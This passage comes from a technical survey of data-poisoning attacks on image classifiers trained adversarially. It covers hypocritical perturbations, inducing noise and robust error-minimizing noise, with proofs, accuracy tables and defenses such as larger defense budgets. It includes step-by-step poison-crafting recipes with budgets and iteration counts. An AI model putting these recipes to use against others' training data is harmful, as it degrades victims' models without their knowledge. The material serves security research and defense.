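If no weight is negative, the last sum is zero. The poisoner's shift and the defender's shift cancel, leaving the margin of a clean example. A negative weight would only lower the margin, because every feature points toward the correct class on average. Adversarial training on the poisoned data therefore has the same solution as ordinary training on clean data, the weights $(1,\eta,\dots,\eta)$ (Theorem 2 of the 2022 paper). These weights give the brittle classifier that adversarial training was meant to prevent.

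An error-maximizing poison moves every feature the other way, which changes the sign of one term:

$$y\,w\cdot(x-y\epsilon\mathbf 1)-\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|\;=\;y\,w\cdot x-\epsilon\sum_j\big(w_j+|w_j|\big).$$

Each unit of positive weight now carries a penalty of $2\epsilon$. A weak feature contributes only $\eta$ on average, so a positive weight on it gives no net benefit if $\epsilon\ge\eta/2$. A negative weight avoids the extra penalty but uses the feature in the wrong direction, so the best weight is zero. The strong feature still contributes $1-2\epsilon$, which is positive if $\epsilon<1/2$, so the victim learns to use that feature alone. Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper states this result for $\eta/2\le\epsilon<1/2$. This is the same robust classifier that adversarial training produces from clean data when $\epsilon\ge\eta$.

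This example uses $\eta=0.1$, $\epsilon=0.2$, $d=300$ and $\sigma=1/3$. The second and third columns of the table show how much one unit of positive weight adds to the average margin during training, after the defender's worst perturbation. The accuracies are for clean test examples and for test examples an attacker has perturbed by up to 0.2.

| Training data | Strong feature | Each weak feature | Features the victim uses | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
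|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | −0.1 | strong only | 99.87% | 99.2% |
| Error-maximizing poison | 0.6 | −0.3 | strong only | 99.87% | 99.2% |
| Hypocritical perturbations | 1.0 | 0.1 | all | above 99.99% | at most 0.13% |

The last figure is so low because the test examples do not carry the poison. Their weak features average 0.1, and the attacker can move each average to −0.1. With 300 such features at a weight of 0.1, they contribute −3 to the average margin. The strong feature contributes at most 1, so the average is at most −2. The margin is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2/3, so zero is at least three standard deviations above the average, and the margin is positive at most 0.13% of the time. In the paper's bound, the attacker perturbs only the weak features. An attacker who also moves the strong one lowers the average margin to −2.2 and robust accuracy to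 about 0.05%.

The size of this collapse depends on the number of weak features. With the other values unchanged, the brittle classifier's robust accuracy would be about 91% with 30 weak features and 34% with 100. The theorem shows which classifier the victim learns, but the resulting harm depends on the data. The theorem also requires the two budgets to be equal, and a defender with a larger budget can break the cancellation.

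The proofs cover only linear classifiers trained on unlimited Gaussian data. The poisoner's task is also unusually easy, because each feature is a separate number that can move by the full $\epsilon$ without affecting the others. In a photograph, thousands of patterns share the same pixels, so a change that strengthens one may weaken another.

### A slightly robust crafting model

Tao and colleagues took the idea for the crafting model from the same problem. The ordinary classifier there is brittle but withstands very small perturbations, because an attacker with a budget below $\eta$ cannot reverse the weak features. They therefore gave the crafting network a little robustness too, which made the poison much stronger. Of the crafting budgets they tested on CIFAR-10, 2/255 lowered the victim's robust accuracy the most.

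Too much robustness in the crafting model would spoil the poison. If the linear crafting model trains adversarially with a budget above $\eta$, it gives the weak features no weight. Its perturbations then do not change those features, and the victim's own adversarial training removes them as usual.

In the linear problem, ordinary training already produces the ideal crafting model, so that problem does not explain why a slightly robust crafting model works better than one with no robustness. A likely reason is that the noise can change the pixels of a real image only slightly, and this limited change has to be divided among the image's features. An ordinarily trained network uses some features so fragile that a change of 2/255 reverses them. Training with that budget discourages the network from using them, so the noise can go into features that are more useful to the victim but that a test-time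 attacker can still reverse with 8/255. This explanation is an inference from the budgets, and the paper does not test it separately.

The other settings mattered less. A crafting model trained for 10 to 80 epochs worked well, so the poisoner can stop training early to save computing time. A search of 100 steps per image also performed well. The paper charts these comparisons on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by a 20-step PGD attack.

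Fowl and colleagues had already tried an adversarially trained crafting model and got a weak poison. Tao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the noise being designed to maximize error rather than lower loss. But Fowl's group also had a different goal, lowering the natural accuracy of ordinarily trained victims, so its failure doesn't directly test that explanation. Better evidence comes from experiments in which Tao and colleagues made both kinds of noise with the same slightly robust model.

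### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

The main experiment trains a ResNet-18 victim on each of six training sets, using PGD-AT with a defense budget of 8/255. The table gives natural accuracy and robust accuracy against three attacks: FGSM (a single gradient step), PGD-20 (20 steps) and AutoAttack. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Training set | Natural | FGSM | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
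|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.17 | 56.63 | 50.63 | 46.99 |
| DeepConfuse | 81.25 | 54.14 | 48.25 | 44.79 |
| Bilevel error-minimizing noise | 83.67 | 57.51 | 50.74 | 47.25 |
| NTGA | 82.99 | 55.71 | 49.17 | 45.36 |
| Error-maximizing poison of Fowl's group | 77.35 | 53.93 | 49.95 | 46.13 |
| Hypocritical perturbations | 88.07 | 47.93 | 37.61 | 35.44 |

Hypocritical perturbations lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.6 points, about a quarter of the accuracy the victim would have had with clean data. The standard deviation between runs is below one point for both accuracies, so chance is not a plausible explanation. No other poison in the table lowers robust accuracy by more than 2.2 points. The ranking of poisons by damage is almost the reverse of the ranking under ordinary training, where hypocritical perturbations did the least damage and the error-maximizing poison did the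 most.

The victim's higher natural accuracy makes the loss of robustness look smaller than it is. AutoAttack could change the answer for about 43% of the images that a model trained on clean data got right, and for about 60% of those that a model trained on hypocritical perturbations got right.

Tao and colleagues contrast their result with the work of Liu and colleagues, who had developed a grayscale version of bilevel error-minimizing noise and concluded that adversarial training prevents a drop in accuracy on both clean and adversarially perturbed images. The table supports this conclusion for the original bilevel noise, which leaves robust accuracy unchanged within the variation between runs. So lowering the loss is not enough to make a poison work against adversarial training. The bilevel noise probably relies on shortcuts that adversarial training removes.

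As expected from the linear problem, hypocritical perturbations raise natural accuracy and lower robust accuracy. However, the real network keeps three quarters of its robust accuracy, while almost none is left in the worked example. Changing the number of weak features would let the formulas produce nearly any drop in robust accuracy, so the experiment cannot confirm the model's details. A single crafting network may also find only some of the non-robust features that a victim could learn.

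A separate experiment gives more direct evidence that the victim learns such features. Tao and colleagues repeated the relabeling test of Ilyas and colleagues, in which small perturbations are the only useful signal a new classifier can learn from. They computed the perturbations with two adversarially trained networks, one for clean CIFAR-10 images and one for poisoned images. The new classifier reached a natural accuracy of 27.46% with perturbations from the clean-data network and 56.77% with those from the poisoned network.

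Since guessing gives 10%, the features from the poisoned network carried far more information about the classes. By construction, a small perturbation could also change them. The theory predicts this combination for the poisoned network, and it would explain why the network did better on ordinary test images and worse under attack. The comparison doesn't include a network trained on error-maximizing poison, so it can't show whether such a network would have learned fewer of these features.

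### Other datasets and networks

Tao and colleagues used the same crafting model to make both kinds of noise for three more datasets, so the two poisons differed mainly in whether the noise was made to raise or lower the loss. The victim was again a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT at 8/255, and the figures are averages of three runs.

| Dataset | Training set | Natural | FGSM | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
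|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Clean | 93.95 | 71.83 | 57.15 | 50.50 |
| SVHN | Error-maximizing | 87.50 | 56.12 | 46.71 | 42.48 |
| SVHN | Hypocritical | 96.06 | 59.41 | 38.17 | 35.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 56.15 | 31.50 | 28.38 | 24.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Error-maximizing | 52.14 | 28.59 | 26.19 | 22.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hypocritical | 62.22 | 26.38 | 21.51 | 18.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Clean | 49.34 | 25.67 | 22.99 | 18.54 |
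| Tiny-ImageNet | Error-maximizing | 49.52 | 22.93 | 20.01 | 16.83 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Hypocritical | 55.92 | 20.21 | 15.61 | 12.53 |

Hypocritical perturbations remove 30% of the AutoAttack accuracy on SVHN, 23% on CIFAR-100 and 32% on Tiny-ImageNet. The losses in percentage points are smaller on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet because robust accuracy was already low there. Natural accuracy rises on all three datasets. The gain on Tiny-ImageNet is the least certain, since the standard deviation between runs was 2.6 points with clean training data and about 2 with poisoned data.

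The main exception to the claim that error-maximizing noise is harmless under adversarial training is SVHN. On SVHN, the noise lowered natural accuracy by 6.5 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 8, while Theorem 1 predicts no loss of either. It also did more damage than hypocritical perturbations on two of the four measures in the table, natural accuracy and accuracy under FGSM.

A weak attack such as FGSM can also underestimate the damage. On SVHN, the network trained on hypocritical perturbations classified 59.41% of images correctly after a single-step attack but only 38.17% after 20 steps, a drop of 21 points. The drop was under 15 points for the network trained on clean data and about 9 for the one trained on error-maximizing perturbations. The stronger attacks are more relevant because robust accuracy should measure how well a network withstands a capable attacker, and under them hypocritical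 perturbations are consistently the more harmful poison.

So far, the victim and the crafting model had the same architecture. Tao and colleagues also trained other architectures on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The next table gives robust accuracy under PGD-20, with natural accuracy in parentheses.

| Victim network | Clean | Error-maximizing | Hypocritical |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 47.37 (77.15) | 44.70 (73.24) | 34.34 (87.20) |
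| ResNet-18 | 51.03 (81.19) | 48.32 (78.67) | 37.95 (89.25) |
| GoogLeNet | 50.67 (83.03) | 47.72 (79.34) | 37.03 (87.61) |
| DenseNet-121 | 49.92 (80.08) | 48.00 (78.17) | 37.58 (88.04) |
| MobileNetV2 | 48.51 (80.83) | 45.90 (74.61) | 35.58 (87.04) |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 53.91 (85.81) | 51.01 (82.43) | 41.07 (89.14) |

Hypocritical perturbations lowered every network's robust accuracy by between 12.3 and 13.6 points, while error-maximizing noise lowered it by between 1.9 and 3.0. The poisoner gained no clear advantage from matching the victim's architecture, since GoogLeNet lost slightly more than ResNet-18. DenseNet-121, which had resisted the random class-wide patterns in 2021, lost 12.3 points here. One would expect these results if the perturbations strengthen image features that many kinds of network can use.

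The transfer tests changed only the victim's network. The poisoner still had a crafting model trained on clean data from the same dataset, and still perturbed every image the victim used. Those conditions fit an owner releasing a complete dataset better than a spammer contributing part of one. But an owner would want this poison only if the people likely to train on the data cared mostly about robustness.

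### Why natural accuracy gives no warning

A defender who checked only natural accuracy would mistake the poison's effect for an improvement. Adversarial training normally lowers natural accuracy, so the gain of almost six points on CIFAR-10 would look like a welcome reduction in that drop. Tao and colleagues call the attack "more insidious" because the higher score could encourage someone to deploy the model.

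The victim's 88.07% is close to the 88.31% that *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports for a model trained on clean data with a weaker defense (a budget of 2/255). The training setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the explanation from the linear problem, where the poison cancels the defender's perturbations and leaves the victim with something closer to ordinary training.

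Measuring robust accuracy may not help either if the defender uses images from the poisoned source. In the linear example, held-out poisoned data has the same extra 0.2 on every feature as the training data. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can at most remove that extra, so the brittle classifier would still be right more than 99.99% of the time. On clean data, the same attacker makes it fail at least 99.8% of the time.

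Real networks may not behave as neatly. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, reused the recipe with the same crafting budget, 10 epochs and 100-step search, but perturbed the test images as well as the training images. On CIFAR-10, the poison narrowed the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy, which is usually large because adversarially trained networks tend to overfit. On CIFAR-100, larger attack budgets narrowed the gap further but also lowered robust test accuracy.

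In that experiment, the robust accuracy would have been a warning, but the small gap would have been misleading, because a small gap normally means that a model has generalized well. The paper gives these results only as charts. Its victim models trained with a defense budget of 4/255, half the attack budget used on CIFAR-10, so the results do not show how strong the effect would be with equal budgets.

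A reliable check needs trustworthy clean images, a strong attack such as AutoAttack, and an estimate of the expected robust accuracy. The estimate is easy to overlook, but without it, a robust accuracy of 35% on CIFAR-10 might not look suspicious. That figure is poor for this training method, but adversarially trained networks often fail on most attacked images. Even with clean training data, the ResNet-18 in this experiment failed on 53% of them.

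## 2022: how much more adversarial training the defender needs

At the usual defense budget of 8/255, hypocritical perturbations reduce the victim's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about a quarter. The victim can respond by training against larger perturbations, and Tao and colleagues worked out how much larger they need to be.

### Why twice the attack budget is enough

In the earlier example, a test-time attacker could lower a color value to 92. A defense budget of 8 doesn't cover that value, because it is 16 below the poisoned value of 108. A budget of 16 covers 92 to 124, which includes every value the attacker can reach.

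The same argument works for whole images:

1. The poisoner moves the training image $x_i$ by $p_i$, which has a size of at most $\epsilon$.
2. An attacker moves the clean image by $\delta$, which also has a size of at most $\epsilon$.
3. The attacked image $x_i+\delta$ differs from the poisoned image $x_i+p_i$ by $\delta-p_i$, which has a size of at most $2\epsilon$.
4. A search that covers everything within $2\epsilon$ of the poisoned image therefore covers the attacked image too.

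The highest loss in the larger range cannot be below the highest loss the attacker can cause:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x_i+\delta),\,y_i)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta'\|\le 2\epsilon} L(f(x_i+p_i+\delta'),\,y_i).$$

Adding this up over the training set gives Theorem 4 of the 2022 paper. It holds for any dataset and any poison within the budget, even if the poisoner knows how the victim will train. The poison's budget $\epsilon_a$ can differ from the radius $\epsilon_t$ up to which the victim wants robustness, and the same steps then give a sufficient defense budget of $\epsilon_a+\epsilon_t$. Setting $\epsilon_t=0$ gives the 2021 result for natural accuracy.

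The paper describes $2\epsilon$ as sufficient to ensure robustness, but the proof only gives an upper bound on the loss, and that bound may be high. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, ran PGD-AT on clean CIFAR-10 with a defense budget of 16/255. The model classified 26.73% of test images correctly under a strong attack of that size. As with the 2021 bound, the theorem can guarantee at most 26.73% accuracy, although the model's measured accuracy against attacks of 8/255 was 46.21%. The 2021 caveat about generalizing to new images also applies.

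### The exact threshold in the Gaussian model

In the earlier example with 300 weak features, $\eta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, hypocritical perturbations raise the strong feature's average from 1 to 1.2 and each weak feature's from 0.1 to 0.3. Adversarial training then lowers these averages by the defense budget, and the victim's weights depend on what remains.

The classifier stops using the weak features when the defense budget reaches 0.3, which is $\epsilon+\eta$. The defender needs $\epsilon$ to undo the poisoner's shift and another $\eta$ to remove each weak feature's original average. By Theorem 3, this budget produces the robust classifier, which uses only the strong feature, and any smaller budget leaves some weight on all the weak features. The next table, calculated from the same formulas, shows the results for defense budgets near the threshold when the test-time attacker has a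 budget of 0.2.

| Defense budget | Strong feature's remaining average | Each weak feature's remaining average | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | above 99.99% | 0.05% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 | above 99.99% | 4% |
| 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.02 | above 99.99% | 66% |
| 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.01 | above 99.99% | 92% |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 | 99.87% | 99.2% |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | 99.87% | 99.2% |

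Raising the budget halfway to the threshold has almost no effect here, and most of the robust accuracy returns just before the budget reaches the threshold. Going past the threshold to $2\epsilon=0.4$ does no harm, because no useful feature has an average between 0.1 and 1.

A photograph probably has features of different strengths. By the same arithmetic, removing a poisoned feature with an original average of $a$ takes a budget of $\epsilon+a$. An attacker can reverse only features with an average below $\epsilon$, so a budget of $2\epsilon$ removes all of them. But a real poison can't strengthen every feature by the full $\epsilon$, since features share pixels. A budget of $2\epsilon$ may therefore also remove features that the poison hardly changed and an attacker could not have reversed. If so, the best budget for a real network would be between $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$.

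### The search on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues looked for the best defense budget between 8/255 and 16/255, keeping the attack budget and the test-time attacks at 8/255. Measured by accuracy under PGD-20, the best budget was 12/255 for TRADES and 14/255 for both PGD-AT and MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. They advise using a defense budget of 1.5 to 1.75 times the attack budget.

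They also kept PGD-AT at 8/255 and altered the training images in ways that might disrupt the poison. They used random noise, Gaussian smoothing (a slight blur), Cutout (which blanks out part of each image) and AutoAugment (which applies a preset mix of image transformations). All results are percentages averaged over three runs, for ResNet-18 victims trained on hypocritically perturbed CIFAR-10.

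| Defense | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, 8/255 | 88.07 | 37.61 | 35.44 |
| with random noise | 87.62 | 38.35 | 36.25 |
| with Gaussian smoothing | 83.95 | 42.80 | 40.07 |
| with Cutout | 88.26 | 39.77 | 37.61 |
| with AutoAugment | 86.24 | 40.19 | 35.07 |
| PGD-AT, 14/255 | 80.00 | 52.92 | 48.63 |
| TRADES, 12/255 | 79.63 | 51.77 | 47.83 |
| MART, 14/255 | 77.29 | 53.82 | 47.67 |

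Raising the PGD-AT budget to 14/255 raises AutoAttack accuracy by 13.2 points and lowers natural accuracy by 8.1. Smoothing is the best of the added measures, but it raises AutoAttack accuracy by only 4.6 points and lowers natural accuracy by 4.1, so the larger budget gains more AutoAttack accuracy per point of natural accuracy lost. Cutout gains 2.2 points without lowering natural accuracy. AutoAugment seems to help under PGD-20, but the gain disappears under AutoAttack.

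MART also looks better under the weaker attack, with the highest PGD-20 accuracy in the table but the lowest AutoAttack accuracy of the three methods with enlarged budgets. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) had already reported that MART can make a network's gradients less useful to weak attacks without making the network equally robust to strong ones. In an extreme case, a network trained with MART scored 71.08% under PGD-20 and 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks. The three methods differ by about a point under AutoAttack, which is too little to make any of them a clear winner.

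The 48.63% is slightly higher than the 46.99% that PGD-AT reached on clean data, but the model trained on poisoned data used a defense budget of 14/255 and the clean-data model used 8/255. The difference therefore does not show that poisoned images are better for robustness. A fair comparison would need a model trained on clean images at 14/255, which the paper's tables do not include.

Changing the defense budget can affect robust accuracy even without a poison. In *Uncovering the Limits*, raising it from 8/255 to 9.6/255 on clean CIFAR-10 increased accuracy against attacks of 8/255 from 50.80% to 51.81%. When Addepalli and colleagues raised the budget to 16/255, this accuracy fell from 48.58% to 46.21%. The 1.6-point difference between the poisoned and clean results is within this range, so we can conclude only that the larger budget brings robust accuracy back to about its normal level.

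Natural accuracy gives a rough estimate of how much of the defense the poison cancels. The 88.07% on poisoned data at 8/255 is close to the figure in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* for clean data at 2/255, and the 80.00% at 14/255 is just as close to that paper's 80.59% for clean data at 8/255. In both pairs, the poison appears to cancel about 6/255 of the defense budget, compared with the full 8/255 in the linear model. The estimate is based on only two pairs of results, with different training setups.

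### What the poisoned images are still worth

In these experiments, the poisoner perturbed every training image. In other experiments, Tao and colleagues left part of CIFAR-10 clean and compared training on the whole mixture with training on the clean part alone. The table shows accuracy under PGD-20, with natural accuracy in parentheses.

| Share of clean images | Clean part alone | With error-maximizing poison | With hypocritical perturbations |
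|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.65 (63.90) | 48.33 (77.71) | 41.51 (87.49) |
| 20% | 37.99 (70.99) | 48.23 (76.94) | 43.66 (88.30) |
| 40% | 44.95 (77.11) | 49.68 (78.54) | 46.98 (86.46) |
| 60% | 47.17 (80.33) | 50.15 (82.46) | 49.20 (85.29) |
| 80% | 49.78 (81.60) | 51.21 (82.03) | 50.56 (82.72) |

They took their test of success from Fowl and colleagues, who call a poison effective if training on the clean and poisoned images together is not significantly better than training on the clean images alone. By that standard, hypocritical perturbations fail when little of the data is clean. With a tenth of the images clean, adding the poisoned ones raises robust accuracy by 10.9 points and natural accuracy by 23.6. The robust gain shrinks to 5.7 points with a fifth of the images clean and to about 2 points with two fifths, but a victim with more clean data also has less to gain from any extra data.

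The paper nevertheless presents the results as a success, because robust accuracy was often lower than with a fully clean dataset and always lower than with the error-maximizing poison. Both comparisons are correct and show that the perturbations make the images less useful, but the test from Fowl's group is whether the images are still useful at all.

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* interprets the improvement over training on the clean part alone as the information a model gains from the poisoned images. A fully clean dataset would have raised PGD-20 accuracy from 30.65% to about 50.6%, and the poisoned images provided a little over half of that improvement. Training on the fully poisoned dataset gave 37.61%, about the same robustness as training on 10,000 clean images, and much higher natural accuracy.

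An owner who wants to keep a trainer from benefiting would therefore do better not to release the images, because images with hypocritical perturbations still help someone who trains adversarially, especially someone with few images of their own. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* sets a stricter standard, under which adding the poisoned images must make the model worse. The paper's own poison met that standard under ordinary training. Adding the poisoned 95% of the data to the clean 5% lowered natural accuracy by around 9 points, from about 75%. Hypocritical perturbations do not meet the standard for robust accuracy at any proportion in the table.

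An attacker who controls only part of the data does no better. When 20% of the images are poisoned, robust accuracy is practically the same as with none. At 40%, it falls by about 1.5 percentage points. Large losses appear only when most of the images are poisoned.

### The cost of a larger budget

Tao and colleagues note that the larger defense budget lowers natural accuracy, that finding a good value takes time, and that training against large perturbations may require far more data. In the supplementary material, they add that the search for a good budget could increase carbon emissions. Each candidate budget needs its own adversarial training run, which in these experiments meant 100 epochs with a ten-step search for perturbations on every batch. They suggest combining the larger budget with methods that reduce the loss of natural accuracy, such as FAT, but leave this for future work.

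Natural accuracy falls because a large perturbation can make an image resemble another class, while adversarial training keeps the original label. Addepalli and colleagues show a picture of a frog that looks partly like a deer after a perturbation of 16/255. Training the model to call it a frog conflicts with what the model learns from real pictures of deer. The researchers also note that at 32/255 an attack often changes what a person would call the image.

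Their results on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 show how much doubling the adversarial training budget would harm a victim's model. They measure robust accuracy using AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

| Method | Natural accuracy, trained at 8/255 | Natural accuracy, trained at 16/255 | Robust accuracy, trained at 8/255 | Robust accuracy, trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 81.12% | 64.93% | 48.58% | 46.21% |
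| FAT | 84.36% | 75.27% | 48.14% | 47.34% |
| TRADES | 80.53% | 75.30% | 49.42% | 35.12% |

With PGD-AT, doubling the budget as a precaution reduces robustness only a little but lowers natural accuracy by 16 points. With TRADES, it lowers robust accuracy by 14 points, which is more than hypocritical perturbations lowered it for PGD-AT at the usual budget. A victim who takes this precaution with TRADES could therefore do more harm than the poison would have. FAT loses the least accuracy overall, but Tao and colleagues did not test it against hypocritical perturbations.

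### Choosing a budget without knowing the poisoner's

The advice to use 1.5 to 1.75 times the attack budget assumes that the victim knows that budget. It was always 8/255 in the experiments, but a real poisoner need not disclose it or use the same value. Tao and colleagues mention a rival poison with an attack budget of 32/255. To be sure of covering attacks of 8/255 after such a poison, the victim would need a defense budget of 40/255, which is large enough that perturbations often change what the picture shows. Such a poison would also be easier to see, so an owner who wants to keep the images attractive has some reason to use a smaller budget.

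The defense budget also has a theoretical lower limit. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* proves that if the attack budget is more than four times the defense budget, a poisoner can make the data linearly separable even after the changes that adversarial training makes. The victim could then fit the labels without learning the pictures. For an attack budget of 8/255, a defense budget below 2/255 is therefore unsafe even for natural accuracy. Between this limit and the sum of the two budgets, the theory does not settle what will work on real images.

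Finding the best budget requires clean images. Tao and colleagues chose 14/255 by measuring robust accuracy on unaltered test images, which a victim with only poisoned data does not have. Using held-out poisoned images instead would lead to the wrong choice in the Gaussian example, because the robust classifier scores 99.87% on them under attacks of 0.2, slightly less than the brittle one.

The 14/255 result also comes from a poison that Tao and colleagues tuned against victims who train at 8/255. A poisoner who expects a larger defense budget could choose a different crafting model and put more noise into features that remain useful at 14/255. Only a budget of 16/255 has a bound that covers such a poison.

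## 2021 to 2026: rival poisons, independent tests and other defenses

Hypocritical perturbations lower robust accuracy with an attack budget no larger than the defense budget, but they raise natural accuracy. At about the same time, two other groups tried to make poisons that would keep natural accuracy low even after adversarial training. Both gave the poisoner a larger budget than the defender, so the 2021 bound on natural loss does not apply to their poisons.

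### Inducing noise and a budget of 32/255

In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) started from the error-maximizing poison that pushes each image toward a chosen wrong class. They set the attack budget at 32/255, four times the victim's defense budget of 8/255, and looked for what else the poison needed.

Noise crafted with an ordinarily trained model had almost no effect on this victim, while noise crafted with an adversarially trained one lowered its robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%. Their explanation is that an ordinary model supplies only non-robust features, which the victim's adversarial training discards.

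The choice of wrong class mattered too. The poison failed when they picked the target at random for each image, or used the wrong class to which the crafting model gave the highest or lowest probability. It worked when every image in a class had the same target, such as the next class in the list. Fowl and colleagues had found this consistency very useful on ImageNet.

The largest gain came from training the crafting model together with the noise. Starting from a crafting model with random parameters, the procedure repeats these steps:

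1. Hold the crafting model still and take 60 gradient steps of size 2/255 that push each image toward its target class.
2. Train the crafting model adversarially for 30 steps on the noisy images, using the target classes as labels.
3. Stop when the model assigns at least 99% of the noisy images to their targets.

The poisoner then releases the images with their true labels. The loop usually ends within five rounds, before the crafting model has gone through the whole dataset once. Noise from this loop reduced the victim model's robust accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 31.4% for noise from a fixed, adversarially trained model.

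The next table gives natural accuracy followed by robust accuracy under PGD-20, in percent, for a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT at 8/255.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.14 / 51.71 | 91.43 / 56.88 | 57.52 / 27.18 |
| Error-maximizing poison of Fowl's group | 78.83 / 47.89 | 87.52 / 43.49 | 51.21 / 24.81 |
| Bilevel error-minimizing noise | 73.42 / 13.34 | 58.54 / 2.84 | 51.45 / 21.84 |
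| Inducing noise | 56.52 / 0.57 | 63.88 / 0.46 | 46.72 / 11.52 |

Much of this damage probably comes from the budget. In tests by Tao's group, bilevel noise at 8/255 left robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 unchanged, but here bilevel noise lowered it to 13.34%, and on SVHN it hurt natural accuracy more than inducing noise did. Another comparison supports this. When Wang and colleagues trained the crafting model ordinarily inside the loop, the victim's robust accuracy still fell by about 46 points, only about 5 points less than with the full method, while natural accuracy fell by about 16 points instead of 29. So once the crafting model learns alongside the noise, its robustness matters mainly for natural accuracy.

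The victim's robust training accuracy exceeded 95% on the poisoned data, compared with about 70% on clean images. An inexperienced developer might be pleased with the higher number, but one who knows the usual figure could take it as a warning.

A larger defense budget removes most of the effect:

| Defense budget | Clean data, natural / PGD-20 | Inducing noise, natural / PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.62 / 29.26 | 18.05 / 0 |
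| 4/255 | 90.17 / 41.05 | 22.16 / 0 |
| 8/255 | 85.14 / 51.71 | 56.52 / 0.57 |
| 16/255 | 67.94 / 52.54 | 67.36 / 44.25 |
| 32/255 | 34.50 / 29.38 | 32.53 / 27.83 |

At half the attack budget, the victim's natural accuracy is almost the same as with clean data. But that defense lowers natural accuracy. The best result in the poisoned column is 67.36%, about 18 points below what the victim could have reached with clean images at 8/255. The larger defense against hypocritical perturbations left natural accuracy at 80%.

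A perturbation of 32/255 also has a drawback for the poisoner, because it is about an eighth of the full color range and can visibly change a picture. Wang and colleagues print examples and argue that the pictures still match their labels. That may be enough for a research dataset, but an owner who wants the photographs to look untouched would probably object.

The poison also must cover nearly all the training data to work. With a fifth of CIFAR-10 left clean, the victim model reached 80.57% natural and 37.92% robust accuracy, slightly more than when trained on the clean fifth alone (73.98% and 35.15%).

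### What the extra budget does to each kind of poison

The Gaussian model from the earlier sections shows why a larger budget can revive an error-maximizing poison. With an attack budget $\epsilon_a$ and a defense budget $\epsilon_d$, the poison moves each weak feature's average from $\eta$ to $\eta-\epsilon_a$, and adversarial training moves it back toward zero by up to $\epsilon_d$. The weak features keep a negative weight only if

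$$\epsilon_a>\epsilon_d+\eta.$$

In the earlier example with 300 weak features, $\eta=0.1$ and a defense budget of 0.2, an equal attack budget makes the victim drop the weak features, and it classifies 99.87% of clean examples correctly. With an attack budget of 0.4, the remaining averages are 0.4 for the strong feature and −0.1 for each weak one. On clean examples, the weak features contribute −3 to the average margin and the strong feature only 0.4, so the victim misclassifies nearly all of them. A hypocritical perturbation with the same budget of 0.4 leaves every weight positive and natural accuracy above 99.99%.

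Real networks behave this way only if the crafting model suits the victim. An ordinarily trained crafting model puts the noise into fragile patterns, and doubling or quadrupling the budget strengthens patterns that the victim does not rely on. This would explain why the poison from Fowl's group barely affected the victims in the table above.

### Robust error-minimizing noise

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, kept the loss-lowering direction and changed the crafting procedure. Bilevel noise makes the loss on each training image low, but adversarial training searches near that image for a point where the loss is high again. They therefore looked for noise that keeps the loss low even after such a search. With $\epsilon_c$ for the crafting budget, robust error-minimizing noise (REM) solves

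$$\min_f\ \sum_i\ \min_{\|p_i\|\le\epsilon_a}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon_c} L(f(x_i+p_i+\delta_i),\,y_i).$$

From right to left, an imagined defender raises the loss, the poisoner chooses the noise that keeps this raised loss as low as possible, and the crafting model trains on the result.

The attack budget has to be larger than the crafting budget. Otherwise, the imagined defender can choose $\delta_i=-p_i$ and undo the noise completely, so the loss after the search can never be lower than the loss on the clean image. The 2021 defense uses the same argument from the defender's side. Fu and colleagues found that setting the crafting budget to half the attack budget gave the most consistent protection.

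The noise also had to remain effective under data augmentation, the random flips and crops that most developers apply to training images. The attack therefore averaged the gradient over several randomly transformed copies of each image, a technique known as expectation over transformation (EOT). With an attack budget of 8/255 and a defense budget of 4/255, the noise reduced the victim's natural accuracy from 89.51% on clean data to 48.16% with EOT, but only to 89.41% without it.

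Solving the three nested problems takes a lot of computing. For each batch of images, the noise search takes 10 steps. Each step uses 5 transformed copies, and each copy needs a 10-step attack plus one more gradient for the noise. That makes 550 gradient computations per batch, for 5,000 batches. On CIFAR-10, the full process took 22.6 hours on one graphics card, compared with 0.4 hours for bilevel noise and 0.5 for the error-maximizing poison.

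The table gives the natural accuracy of a ResNet-18, in percent, for different pairs of budgets. The crafting budget for REM was 4/255 in the first three rows and 8/255 in the last two.

| Attack budget | Defense budget | Clean | Error-maximizing | Bilevel noise | REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | none (ordinary training) | 94.66 | 22.51 | 13.20 | 27.09 |
| 8/255 | 2/255 | 92.37 | 90.53 | 71.43 | 30.69 |
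| 8/255 | 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.02 | 88.62 | 48.16 |
| 16/255 | 4/255 | 89.51 | 87.60 | 41.95 | 28.31 |
| 16/255 | 8/255 | 84.79 | 82.56 | 64.71 | 36.37 |

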